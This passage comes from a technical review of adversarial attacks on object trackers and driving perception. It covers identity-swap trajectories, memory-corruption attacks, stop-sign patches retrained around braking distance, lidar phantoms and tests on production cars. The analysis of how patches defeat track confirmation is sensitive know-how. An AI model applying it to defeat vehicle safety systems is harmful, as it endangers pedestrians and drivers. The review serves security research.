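The countermeasure worked better for some trackers than for others. At the widest setting, F&F still lowered DeepSORT's IDF1 by 7.8 points, compared with 1.2 for StrongSORT and 2.1 for MOTDT. Shin and colleagues write that the change also defeats hijacking, but they left it out of their comparison. Their clips were 30 frames long, too short to show the wrong matches that a wide region can cause after a long gap.

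BankTweak becomes stronger as the region widens, because each of the two people has to be an acceptable match for the other's track. Widening the region to stop F&F therefore makes BankTweak easier. The scores above come from the widest setting, which is the most favourable one for BankTweak.

### Swaps caused by the way someone walks

An attacker may not need to alter the image. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, had one pedestrian approach another and abruptly change speed. A Kalman filter assumes steady motion, so its predicted position for the attacker can land on the other person. If swapping the two people's matches between predictions and detected boxes gives a better total fit than the correct matches, the attacker's identity passes to the other person, even if every detected box is correct.

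In CARLA simulations, a computer planned the attacker's path and the tracker received exact bounding boxes. The attack succeeded in every run against SORT, and in 45% to 93% of runs against five other trackers. When simulated pedestrians crossed paths at random, the trackers swapped identities in 0% to 16% of runs.

Real people following simple instructions succeeded less often. The researchers filmed them from a rooftop, from a stationary car as they crossed in front, and from a moving car as they walked alongside. The table gives the success rate for people in similar clothing, followed by how often swaps occurred when they crossed paths without trying to cause them.

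| Tracker | Moving car | Stationary car | Rooftop camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 30% / 15% | 37.5% / 16% | 30% / 8% |
| ByteTrack | 20% / 10% | 37.5% / 16% | 40% / 12% |
| OC-SORT | 40% / 5% | 35% / 10% | 27.5% / 6% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 45% / 20% | 30% / 12% | 45% / 14% |
| BoT-SORT | 20% / 5% | 37.5% / 10% | 6.5% / 4% |
| StrongSORT | 15% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The attack raised the rate in 16 of the 18 comparisons. These aren't 18 independent results, because all six trackers processed the same footage. With about 40 attempts per setting, a difference such as 20% versus 10% could also be due to chance. Different clothing helped the trackers that compare appearance. For example, BoT-SORT's rate with the stationary car fell from 37.5% to 17.5%.

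In the rooftop trials, StrongSORT never passed the attacker's identity to the other person, but it lost track of the attacker and assigned a new identity in 60% of attempts. BoT-SORT assigned a new identity in 80%. In separate tests, DeepSORT swapped identities in 22.5% to 40% of ordinary crossings and in 50% to 75% of attacks. Software that relies on DeepSORT therefore has to cope with frequent identity errors even without an attack.

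### Trackers with a learned memory

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* tests five trackers of the MOTR type. These trackers represent each object with a track query, a learned list of numbers that encodes the object's appearance and motion. In each frame, the network combines the image with the queries from the previous frame, gives each query a box and a score, and updates the queries for the next frame.

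A tracker without a separate matching step has no simple count of matches or misses to compare with H or R. It continues a track if the track's query scores high enough to keep one of a limited number of places. An implementation could tolerate a few low scores before dropping a track, but the scores depend on the stored query, which an attack can corrupt.

The trackers described so far use a rule to keep a track through a set number of misses. In a learned-memory tracker, a track persists because each query helps to produce the next one. This dependence can carry an object through a brief disturbance, but it can also carry an error into clean frames.

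*Out of Sight, Out of Track* overstates how much this differs from older trackers, which it describes as resetting in every frame. A Kalman filter carries velocity errors forward, and BankTweak works by leaving false entries in a tracker's feature bank. But an engineer can use a formula to calculate how quickly a filter with known gains will recover, and has no such formula for a learned query.

The paper presents two attacks that each alter a single frame. One floods the tracker with false tracks that displace real ones. The other corrupts the tracker's memory by making each query differ from the previous one. The table shows results on MOT20 in HOTA, a combined score for detection and identity.

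| Tracker | No attack | Flooding | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 55.1% | 42.6% | 40.4% |
| MOTRv2 | 59.6% | 29.6% | 56.7% |
| MeMOTR | 69.6% | 57.7% | 37.7% |
| Samba | 62.5% | 46.9% | 54.9% |
| CO-MOT | 64.3% | 33.4% | 49.3% |

The largest drops were about 30 points. In two of those cases, memory corruption on MeMOTR and flooding on CO-MOT, the rate of identity switches also rose more than tenfold. Other combinations of attack and tracker produced much smaller drops, such as only 3 points for memory corruption on MOTRv2. Which attack worked better depended on the tracker.

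Targeting the memory matters for some of these trackers. A standard attack that ignored the memory lowered MeMOTR's score only to 60.7%, while memory corruption lowered it to 37.7%. On CO-MOT, however, the older Daedalus attack did about as much damage as the new flooding attack (33.5% and 33.4%).

Blurring the image slightly, adding noise or shifting its colours helped against flooding. On MOT17, these filters raised MeMOTR's score from 41% to about 63%, close to its normal 67%. Against memory corruption they restored it only to about 57%, and they barely helped MOTR.

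The researchers also simulated two ways of disturbing a real camera: sound that shakes its stabiliser and blurs the picture, and electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes. With three attacked frames, the memory-corruption version lowered HOTA by 5 to 19 points. They did not test it on a working camera or let the tracker's output control a vehicle.

### A wrong identity or a missing object

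Missing and false objects lower HOTA's detection accuracy, while wrong identities lower its association accuracy, and these errors matter differently to a driver. The scores below for F&F and BankTweak exclude the attacked frames, so they reflect only the effects that remained after the attack.

| Attack and tracker | Detection accuracy | Association accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| F&F, SORT, MOT20 | 72.5% → 71.1% | 85.4% → 61.5% |
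| BankTweak, StrongSORT, MOT17 | 54.3% → 52.9% | 77.8% → 56.8% |
| BankTweak, DeepSORT, MOT17 | 58.4% → 47.5% | 77.6% → 48.6% |
| Memory corruption, MeMOTR, MOT20 | 59.2% → 32.9% | 83.2% → 44.2% |
| Flooding, Samba, MOT20 | 47.8% → 12.4% | 83.3% → 66.3% |

After F&F, SORT missed 9.6% of the people in MOT20, the same share as without an attack. Nearly nine in ten had new identities, but SORT still tracked them in the right places. BankTweak, however, lowered DeepSORT's detection accuracy by 11 points although the detector was working normally, possibly because some people lost their tracks and had to pass the birth threshold again.

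The learned-memory trackers did lose people. In one example, MeMOTR dropped every track after a single attacked frame and began to recover only about 15 frames later, or half a second at 30 frames per second. The tiny per-frame success rate understates the harm here, because the attacker made the tracks disappear without needing a long run of misses. Half a second is still shorter than the one-second gap that raised a following car's required braking from 1.8 to 2.5 m/s² in the earlier example.

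In surveillance, a wrong identity can be harmful by itself, because an operator following a suspect ends up following someone else. A car has to avoid a pedestrian whatever number the tracker has assigned, so a swap matters mainly because it makes the motion estimate wrong. If two people walking in opposite directions at 1.4 m/s swap tracks, each track's velocity is wrong by 2.8 m/s. With the filter gains used earlier, correct boxes reduce this error to less than a tenth of its initial size within 11 frames, or about 0.4 seconds.

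The effect can be larger if the software predicts an object's path from its stored history. Wang, Man and colleagues demonstrated this with Baidu Apollo in CARLA. Two pedestrians walked along the pavement, parallel to the road, and the car passed them normally without an attack. After a swap, Apollo joined one person's past path to the other's current position, predicted that the second person was turning into the road, and braked hard. Both pedestrians were on Apollo's list throughout. This single staged scene doesn't show how often a swap would change a car's driving, and the car braked unnecessarily rather than failing to stop.

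## Driving simulations of missed stops and collisions

Wang and colleagues used their roadside recordings of stop signs to build a closed-loop simulation, in which the software under test drives a simulated car. The RP2 sticker, which fooled YOLOv2 in 71.2% of frames on average, never made the car run a sign it would otherwise have stopped for. The result supports the claim that per-frame scores overstate harm, but the tracker's tolerance of missed frames probably contributed little to it.

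### Five attacks and no missed stops

Wang and colleagues simulated missed detections instead of showing the patches to a simulated camera. They took the sign's position from SVL, a driving simulator, and randomly deleted detections at the rate the real detector had missed the printed sign from the same distance. If a patch had worked in 60% of the filmed frames between 20 and 25 metres, they deleted 60% of the detections in that range. The remaining detections went to a tracker with a Kalman filter, then to Apollo's lane-following planner and the speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They ran the simulation ten times at each of three approach speeds, 25, 30 and 35 mph, and counted a violation whenever the car passed the stop line.

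The researchers tested five attack-detector pairs. RP2 targeted YOLOv2. FTE, a patch that Wei Jia and colleagues published in 2022, targeted YOLOv3 (53.3% success) and YOLOv5 (41.0%). SIB, which Yue Zhao and colleagues published in 2019, targeted YOLOv3 (53.1%) and Faster R-CNN (5.2%). The reported violation rate was 0% for all five pairs.

The next table shows how the success of RP2 and FTE depended on distance. The "redesigned" rows are for a later version of each patch.

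| Frames in which the detector missed the sign | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | 30–35 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv2, RP2 redesigned | 88.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 0% | 12.7% | 57.1% | 99.4% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, FTE redesigned | 34.7% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 0% | 0.3% | 11.8% | 51.6% | 96.1% |
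| YOLOv5, FTE redesigned | 4.3% | 47.2% | 93.4% | 99.7% | 100% |

Braking at 6 m/s², the car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. The original patches worked nearly all the time at long range but much less often near these stopping distances. At 30 mph, the tracker has to be tracking the sign before the car is 15 metres away. Between 15 and 20 metres, FTE hid the sign from YOLOv5 in only 0.3% of frames, and SIB hid it from YOLOv3 in 9.6%. Wang and colleagues found that the tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached its braking distance.

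The zero violation rates are based on fewer runs than the three speeds suggest. A later table in the same paper leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph, because the car also ran the unaltered stop sign at those speeds. YOLOv2 never detected that sign beyond 20 metres, so a car relying on this detector could hardly stop in time from 35 mph. The evidence that an attack with 71.2% per-frame success did no harm therefore comes from ten runs at 25 mph. Zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

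### A patch built around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then changed how the patches were trained and called the new method SysAdv. Training a patch involves pasting it onto a sign in many images and adjusting it until the detector misses the sign in most of them. Earlier attacks varied the sign's size uniformly between a minimum and a maximum. In a real approach, the sign's width in the image is

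s = f × L / D,

where f is the camera's focal length, L the sign's real width and D its distance. At constant speed the car spends the same time on every metre of road, so the number of frames in which the sign has a width near s is proportional to 1/s². The sign takes 7.5 times as many frames to grow from 30 to 40 pixels as from 90 to 100. Uniform training therefore gives far too much weight to close-up views. The first change in SysAdv is to draw sizes in proportion to 1/s².

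The second change limits training to the distances that can affect the outcome. The near limit is the minimum braking distance, because a car any closer can't stop in time even if it detects the sign. The far limit is the distance at which the detector begins to find an unaltered sign. A narrower range also makes training easier. In a purely simulated test, RP2 patches trained on signs 30 to 100 pixels wide succeeded in 70.5% of frames on average, compared with 51.9% for patches trained on signs 30 to 416 pixels wide. The wide range produced a patch that worked 98.6% of the time at 4 to 5 metres, which is too close for the car to stop, and at most 6.1% of the time between 5 and 20 metres.

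Across the six combinations of detector and speed in which the car stopped for an unaltered sign, the first change alone raised the violation rate from 0% to 20%. The second alone raised it to 28%, and both together raised it to 72%. Average per-frame success rose much less. For FTE against YOLOv5, it rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, still below the original RP2's 71.2%. At 35 mph, the patch with the 62.3% average made the car fail to stop in all ten runs.

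### Was there a track to delete?

Wang and colleagues attribute the original failures to SIB's success rate at 15 to 20 metres, which was "not enough to make the tracking vanish before the minimum braking distance". But the car approaches from too far away for the detector to find the sign, so at first there is no track to delete. The patch might succeed just by stopping one from forming.

The measured detection rates are enough to test this. The next table gives the chance that the car reaches its braking distance before the detector has found the sign in four consecutive frames (H = 4). The calculation assumes 20 frames per second and braking at 6 m/s² and, like the simulation, treats frames within each distance range as independent. It does not use the death threshold R.

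| Detector and attack | Speed | Original: chance of no track in time | Original: violations | Redesigned: chance of no track in time | Redesigned: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 25 mph | 29% | 0% | over 99% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 56% | 40% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 30 mph | 14% | 0% | over 99% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 30 mph | under 1% | 0% | 81% | 80% |
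| YOLOv5, FTE | 35 mph | 17% | 0% | over 99% | 100% |

(For YOLOv5 at 25 mph, the redesigned patch is a special version with an extra smoothing term, because the standard one caused no violations.)

Track birth alone accounts for the results with the redesigned patches about as well as can be expected with ten runs per row. It predicts somewhat too many missed stops for the original patches, so the simulated car may have processed more frames per second or had a slightly shorter stopping distance than assumed. Either way, the outcome depended on whether the tracker confirmed the sign in time, and hardly at all on how long it would have kept the track without new detections.

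A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues repeated the FTE test on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three sets of thresholds and two braking strengths, a comfortable 3.4 m/s² and a maximum of 6.0 m/s².

| Violation rate | Apollo (H = 4, R = 6) | Autoware.AI (H = 3, R = 5) | Research tracker (H = 4, R = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch, braking at 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 0% | 0% |
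| Redesigned patch, braking at 6.0 m/s² | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Original patch, braking at 3.4 m/s² | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Redesigned patch, braking at 3.4 m/s² | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Raising R from 6 to 40 did not change the redesigned patch's effect. If the patch worked by deleting confirmed tracks, keeping them for two seconds should have protected the car. But with H = 4, the patch leaves a chance of less than one in 10,000 that the tracker confirms the sign before the 20-metre braking point, so there was almost never a confirmed track to keep. The experiment is therefore not evidence that an attack can defeat a long death threshold.

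The row for the original patch and gentle braking shows that the headline result depends on hard braking. The patch never caused a violation at 6.0 m/s², but it caused one in 20% to 50% of runs at 3.4 m/s². These rates are hard to interpret. From 35 mph, a car braking steadily at 3.4 m/s² needs 36 metres to stop. At that range YOLOv5 found the unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames, and Wang and colleagues give no violation rate for an unaltered sign in this test. By the same arithmetic, the original patch should have caused a violation nearly every time, so the car must sometimes have braked earlier or harder than the stated figure implies. Ten runs are also too few to distinguish 20% from 50%.

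### What the stop-sign runs could not show

The simulation deletes detections independently within each distance range, so it could hardly produce the long runs of misses that track deletion requires, the only situation in which R matters. FTE hides the sign from YOLOv5 in 11.8% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, which gives six independent misses in a row a chance of about three in a million. On a real road, where misses cluster, the sign might stay hidden for that whole stretch in one approach and for none of it in the next. A track confirmed at 27 metres could then go without a match for six frames, and Apollo's rule would delete it while the 40-frame rule would keep it.

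Clustering of missed detections would also change the results for the redesigned patch. At 30 mph, the patch hid the sign from YOLOv5 in 47.2% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, the last stretch before braking. If misses were independent from frame to frame, that rate would prevent the four detections in a row needed for confirmation in 81% of approaches. If the detector instead found the sign either throughout that stretch or not at all, the patch would prevent confirmation in only about 47% of approaches.

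Every run included the tracker, so the experiment does not measure what tracking contributed. A planner that reacted to every detection would probably have stopped for the original patches too, because YOLOv5 still detected the FTE sign in 88% of frames at 20 to 25 metres. It would have started braking sooner because it would not have waited for a fourth match.

The finding that no earlier attack caused harm also holds only for signs. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues used the unmodified AdvTshirt pattern to hide a pedestrian, and the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs overall. Each cell below covers ten runs.

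| Collisions, original pattern → redesigned | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% → 50% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 10% → 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 60% → 90% |

Averaged over the nine distance ranges, the original shirt worked against YOLOv5 in 53.1% of frames, while RP2 worked against YOLOv2 in 71.2%. But the shirt still caused collisions in six of ten runs at 35 mph. Between 15 and 25 metres, it worked in 37% of frames, compared with about 6% for the FTE sign. The paper reports no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. Since the car also ran some unaltered stop signs, part of the 47% could be due to the detectors' limited range.

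### Gaps of less than half a second

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) examines how long detection failed, whereas the stop-sign runs varied how often it failed. The simulated car relied on lidar and had two simple controllers. One kept a following distance of at least 1.8 seconds, and the other braked hard when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. The researchers report no collisions in 720 runs without errors, 120 in each of six traffic scenarios.

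When the attack hid the car ahead from the detector for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The crashes came after the car had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late. The system waits until 1.2 seconds before impact to brake, so a 0.6-second delay doubles the deceleration needed to avoid a collision. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the required deceleration rises from 4.2 to 8.3 m/s².

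The 0.3-second gap in the earlier braking example hardly mattered because the follower kept its estimate of the other car's motion and began braking as soon as detections returned. Here the system's memory was shorter than the gap, so it discarded its history and started again. Ganiuly and colleagues give no thresholds for their tracker, but one that coasted for a second would have kept the same track through a 0.4-second gap.

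False objects needed even less time to disrupt driving. A phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in 72.6% of those cases the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The car never hit anything as a result, but braking hard for no reason risks a rear-end collision. Detections that flickered from frame to frame made the car alternate between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs.

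Requiring an obstacle to be present for three consecutive frames before emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7%. This rule is a birth threshold placed in the controller. A different rule, used against disappearances, slowed the car whenever detections became unstable. It reduced collisions in the highway scenario from 27.3% to 9.4% and increased average travel time by 6.8%.

The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. The researchers injected errors directly into the detector's output rather than simulating a physical attack. They name neither the simulator nor the frame rate, so three frames could mean 0.3 seconds at 10 frames per second or 0.1 seconds at 30. They also don't break collisions down by the length of the disappearance, so it is unclear how quickly the risk rises beyond 0.4 seconds. Some baseline figures conflict, as the paper puts peak braking without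 errors at no more than 6.0 m/s² but later reports that 4.8% of baseline cases exceeded 6.5 m/s².

A more detailed driving system gave a similar result for phantoms. *MirrorGuard* (2026) used mirrors to create false lidar returns in front of a car that ran Autoware in the CARLA simulator. In the attacked runs at one mirror angle, all 88 of the car's stop messages referred to a phantom track. A filter then removed 98.9% of the false returns at a mirror tilt of 45 degrees, and the remaining 22 to 40 returns in each run formed no track.

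### Scattered errors and lasting ones

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) is the largest simulation study to vary how errors are spread over time. It covers 18,356 simulated runs of a self-driving car crossing a junction through a stream of traffic. In about half, the researchers corrupted the list of objects sent to the planner, for instance by removing a vehicle, adding one or delaying the whole list.

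The researchers tested each error at probabilities of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, as either an intermittent or a permanent error. For intermittent errors, the program decided at random in every 14.5-millisecond control cycle whether the error occurred, so a 10% error affected a tenth of the cycles in each run. For permanent errors, it decided once per run, so a 10% error affected a tenth of the runs for their entire length. Averaged over the five probabilities, about 18% of cycles were due to contain an error in both cases, so the two sets of runs had roughly the same per-frame error rate but differed in how the errors were grouped.

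Intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.34, and permanent ones by 3.86. The paper's regression figures imply collisions in about 3.0% and 4.8% of runs, up from a baseline of 1.3%. Fewer than one in five of the "permanent" runs contained an error, so the collision rate in those that did was probably around 20%. The same number of errors led to more collisions when they were grouped together, even though this planner had no upstream tracker to compensate for scattered ones. The difference would probably have been larger with a tracker that coasted through missed detections.

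The comparison between the two groups is more reliable than the comparison with the baseline. Even at a probability of 1%, the smallest distance between the car and other vehicles was 1.62 metres shorter than in the baseline, almost as much as at 50% (1.77 metres). An error that occurs in so few runs or cycles can't have that effect, so the baseline runs must have differed in some other way.

In the same study, the odds of a collision did not change significantly when the planner's information was about 0.29 seconds old, but they tripled at 0.58 seconds. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called SlowPerception, which projects phantom objects to overload the perception software. It caused a much longer delay, 2.5 seconds on average, and the simulated car crashed in 97% of runs.

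### How many frames make a crash

A few studies measure in frames how long an error must last to be dangerous. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) ran about 2,000 simulations of Apollo under RoboTack, malware that alters the camera image to shift an object's track and times its attack according to the traffic. RoboTack needed 14 consecutive frames to cause an accident with a pedestrian and 48 with a vehicle, which would be 0.7 and 2.4 seconds at 20 frames per second. It forced emergency braking in 75.2% of runs, whereas attacks with random targets, timing and duration did so in 3 of 131 (2.3%). An attack's length is therefore a poor measure of its danger unless the attack is also well timed.

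*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a safety argument for a car approaching a stopped one, in which the tracker loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses and five more lead to a crash. The nine-miss death threshold thus supplies nearly two-thirds of the margin. A 14-frame attack causes a collision that a 13-frame attack does not, although their per-frame success rates over a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second would be 4.7% and 4.3%. The number of further misses needed for a crash depends on speed and distance, so it would be smaller if the cars were closer when the misses began.

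If the tracker has never had a track for the object, the useful measure is how much warning the planner gets. *OnCue* (2026) tested this without any attack, by having road users emerge from behind obstructions at controlled times. In one group of 110 situations, a planner called PDM-Closed collided in 59.1% when the person or vehicle became visible one second ahead, and in 5.5% when it became visible three seconds ahead. A patch that delays the start of a track by two seconds could shorten the planner's warning by as much. *OnCue* also cautions against counting every avoided collision as a good response, because a car that reaches the conflict point early can pass before the other road user arrives, without having reacted.

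Losing a track can also stop a car from moving. *ADPerf* (2025) slowed a driving system's lidar processing until it dropped frames. The tracker kept an undetected obstacle for up to one second, but the gaps in detection lasted longer, so it treated the obstacle as gone. When the obstacle was detected again, it had no movement history. The software therefore predicted its path badly, kept replanning and left the car frozen.

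### Brakes with their own sensor

Most of these simulations contain a single chain of software from sensor to brakes. Many cars on sale also have a separate emergency braking system and a driver who is supposed to watch the road. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) added both to a simulation of OpenPilot in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. The simulated car travelled at 50 mph towards slower traffic. Once it came within 80 metres of the car ahead, the researchers imitated a patch on that car's rear by making the car appear 10 to 38 metres farther away than it was.

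Without other protection, all 120 runs ended in an accident. The attack created a lasting error in position and did not need missed frames until the two cars were almost touching. At that point, OpenPilot stopped detecting the other car and accelerated. The table shows how many of those accidents each safeguard prevented on its own.

| Safeguard | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the same false distance | 19% |
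| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% |
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% |

Even a perfectly sustained attack on the camera was harmless when the brakes had their own independent sensor. That sensor was assumed to be error-free, and the camera errors were again values inserted into the software. In one scenario, where the car ahead stopped suddenly, OpenPilot crashed in 10 of 20 runs without any attack. A collision rate under attack can therefore also overstate the attacker's contribution.

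## Tests on production cars

The simulations used detectors and trackers whose code is public. Carmakers don't publish theirs, so researchers testing a production car have to print an attack, drive past it and watch the dashboard. Until recently, no paper had tested published road-sign attacks on more than one car model or tried each attack more than once. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four models. Its first author, Ningfei Wang, also led the 2023 stop-sign simulation.

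### Thirty combinations and two successes

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars, labelled C1 to C4, from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They disclose only that the cars are four of these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, so there are five functions to attack.

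The researchers chose three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because each had worked on printed signs against detectors other than the one it was made for. An attacker who can't see inside a car's software depends on this property, called transfer, and has to design the pattern against a public detector, the surrogate. The researchers made one version of each attack with YOLOv5 as the surrogate and one with Faster R-CNN. They tested the six patterns against five functions and drove each of the 30 combinations three times. None of the original code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks. On the original detectors, the copies of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates, and the copy of SIB did better (84.5%, compared with 60.5%).

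The tests took place on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each drive began about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to detect it, and continued at 5 mph, the site's speed limit. An attack failed if the dashboard showed the correct sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. Every car displayed the unaltered signs in all three runs.

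Two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), RP2 made with Faster R-CNN and SIB made with YOLOv5. Both were against C2's stop-sign function, and each worked in all three runs. Each failed when the researchers made it with a different surrogate model. FTE had the highest published transfer rate (89.8%) and RP2 the lowest (18.9%), but FTE never worked, although its inventors had reported fooling a production car.

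The three published transfer rates average 51.6%, and Wang and colleagues describe their own result, 6.67%, as almost a magnitude lower. The published rates are percentages of frames, while the 6.67% is a percentage of combinations judged over whole approaches. If a patch hides a sign in 51.6% of frames at random, a tracker with H = 4 still confirms the sign after an average of 33 frames, or 1.7 seconds at 20 frames per second, and the drive lasted about 22 seconds. Such a patch should fail almost every time, so the gap does not show that the cars' detectors were harder to fool than academic ones.

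The 6.67% is also an average over all six patterns, but an attacker who can rent the target car can try them all and keep the best. With the best pattern, one of the five functions failed completely.

Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely. The true success rate could still be as high as 63% after three failures, or as low as 37% after three successes. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that share counts every car sold by all five candidate brands. Excluding the brand they did not test reduces the share to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. One model also may not represent its whole brand.

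### Signs kept until the car passes them

A second experiment tested how long the cars store a sign in memory after it is hidden. With each car parked, the researchers displayed an unaltered sign at the roadside ahead for one or three seconds, then hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Afterwards, they drove the car past the spot where the sign had been.

If the car had kept a speed limit sign in memory, the limit would appear on the dashboard as the car passed the spot where the sign had been. If it had kept a stop sign in memory, the symbol would stay on the dashboard until the car had passed that spot. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even when it was in view for one second and then out of view for 60 seconds, but C1 never did.

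Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. Hiding a sign after one of these cars has stored it has no effect, because the car drops the sign only when it reaches the sign's location, however long that takes. Coasting, by contrast, is limited by time, typically to three seconds or less. At 20 frames per second, 60 seconds is 1,200 missed frames in a row, compared with 40 to 60 for the longest death thresholds described earlier.

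This design suits signs because they don't move, so the car can calculate where a stored sign is from its own motion alone. A car ahead may brake or turn, so its stored position would soon be wrong, and nothing in these tests suggests that production cars store vehicles or pedestrians in this way. Displaying speed limits requires some memory in any case, because the tested cars displayed a new limit only when they were halfway past the sign, where a forward-facing camera can no longer see it.

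This kind of memory makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack has to work every time the car could store the sign, and makes faking a sign easier, because the attack only has to work once. Suppose the car has five independent chances to store a sign during an approach, and an attack succeeds at each with a probability of 50%. A hiding attack then succeeds in about 3% of approaches and an appearing attack in about 97%, although both have the same per-frame score. The researchers based two new scores, SysHA and SysAA, on this reasoning. The same reasoning applies to defences. A filter that restores detection for a moment can defeat a hiding attack, but a filter against false signs has to work throughout the approach.

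### Why the hiding attacks failed

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. Their own results give that explanation little support.

| Car and sign | Kept a hidden sign for 20–60 seconds? | Attack patterns that worked |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit sign | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit sign | Yes | 0 of 6 |
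| C4, speed limit sign | Yes | 0 of 6 |

C1 resisted every attack even though it did not keep signs, and the only two successful attacks were against a function that does. Five functions are too few to establish a pattern, and C1 might keep a sign for less than 20 seconds, the shortest gap in the experiment. But location-based memory can't explain C1's results, and C1 didn't need it. The test counted a stop-sign attack as a failure if the symbol appeared before the car passed the sign, so detecting the sign for part of the approach could be enough to defeat the attack.

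A simpler explanation is that most of the patterns never worked on the cars' detectors. Their designers optimised them for YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, and the carmakers may use quite different detectors. The two successes disappeared when the surrogate changed, which shows that success depends heavily on how well a pattern matches the detector. If the car detected the patched sign throughout its approach, neither memory nor tracking affected the outcome.

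The low speed also gave the cars more time to confirm the sign. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and about 3 seconds at 35 mph. The next table shows the chance that a tracker with H = 4 never confirms the sign over that distance, assuming 20 frames per second and independent frames.

| Frames in which the patch hides the sign | Sign never confirmed at 35 mph (64 frames) | Sign never confirmed at 5 mph (447 frames) |
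|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | practically 0% |
| 70% | 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 92% | 56% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% |

Speed matters most for moderately strong patches. A patch that hides the sign in 70% of frames would usually succeed at 35 mph and nearly always fail at 5 mph. The real difference is probably smaller, because a slow car mostly takes more pictures of the same views. If the patch's success depended only on distance and angle, the 447 frames at 5 mph would offer hardly more chances to detect the sign than the 64 at 35 mph.

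Slow driving also gives a car time to respond to late detections. At 5 mph it can stop within half a metre, so first detecting a stop sign from two metres away is soon enough. At 35 mph, with braking at 6 m/s², any detection in the last 20 metres comes too late. Patches such as RP2 are often weakest at close range, so some of the 28 failed attacks might have caused missed stops at normal speed. The two successes are more reliable, because those patterns kept the sign off the display throughout a long, slow approach three times in a row.

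Maps can't explain the failures. The researchers had put up the signs temporarily on a roof, where no map would list them.

Wang and colleagues used only unaltered signs in the memory experiment, but repeating it with patched signs could help to separate the remaining explanations. A tester could show a patched sign to a parked C2, C3 or C4 for one second at a chosen distance, remove it, and then drive past the spot. If the sign appeared on the dashboard, the camera must have detected it in that second. Repeating this at several distances would measure how well each patch works against the car's own detector, without access to the software.

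### False signs that last a fraction of a second

Earlier experiments at Ben-Gurion University measured how briefly a false sign can appear and still be detected. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on device with a windscreen camera and a small display that warns the driver. They projected speed limit signs onto a white screen and drove a Renault towards it at about 25 km/h. The device detected signs projected for 100 milliseconds but missed shorter projections, probably because of the camera's frame rate.

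The device checked little beyond the shape of the sign. It accepted speed limit signs in the wrong colours but rejected triangular and star-shaped ones, and it read a nonsensical limit of 88 as 80. When the researchers used a drone to project a 90 km/h sign on a 30 km/h city street, the device reported 90.

The group then tested a car that acts on what it detects, a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot hardware. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) reports these tests along with tests of the Mobileye device. To find how long an image had to be shown, the researchers projected a stop sign onto a screen two metres in front of the Tesla, for durations ranging from a single frame of a 24-frame-per-second video to a full second. Wired magazine reported the resulting times in an article that Ben-Gurion University's website carries as *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images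 Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*.

| System | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mobileye 630 PRO (2019) | 0.1 s | Displayed the false speed limit; shorter projections failed |
| Mobileye 630 (2020) | 0.125 s | Accepted the false sign |
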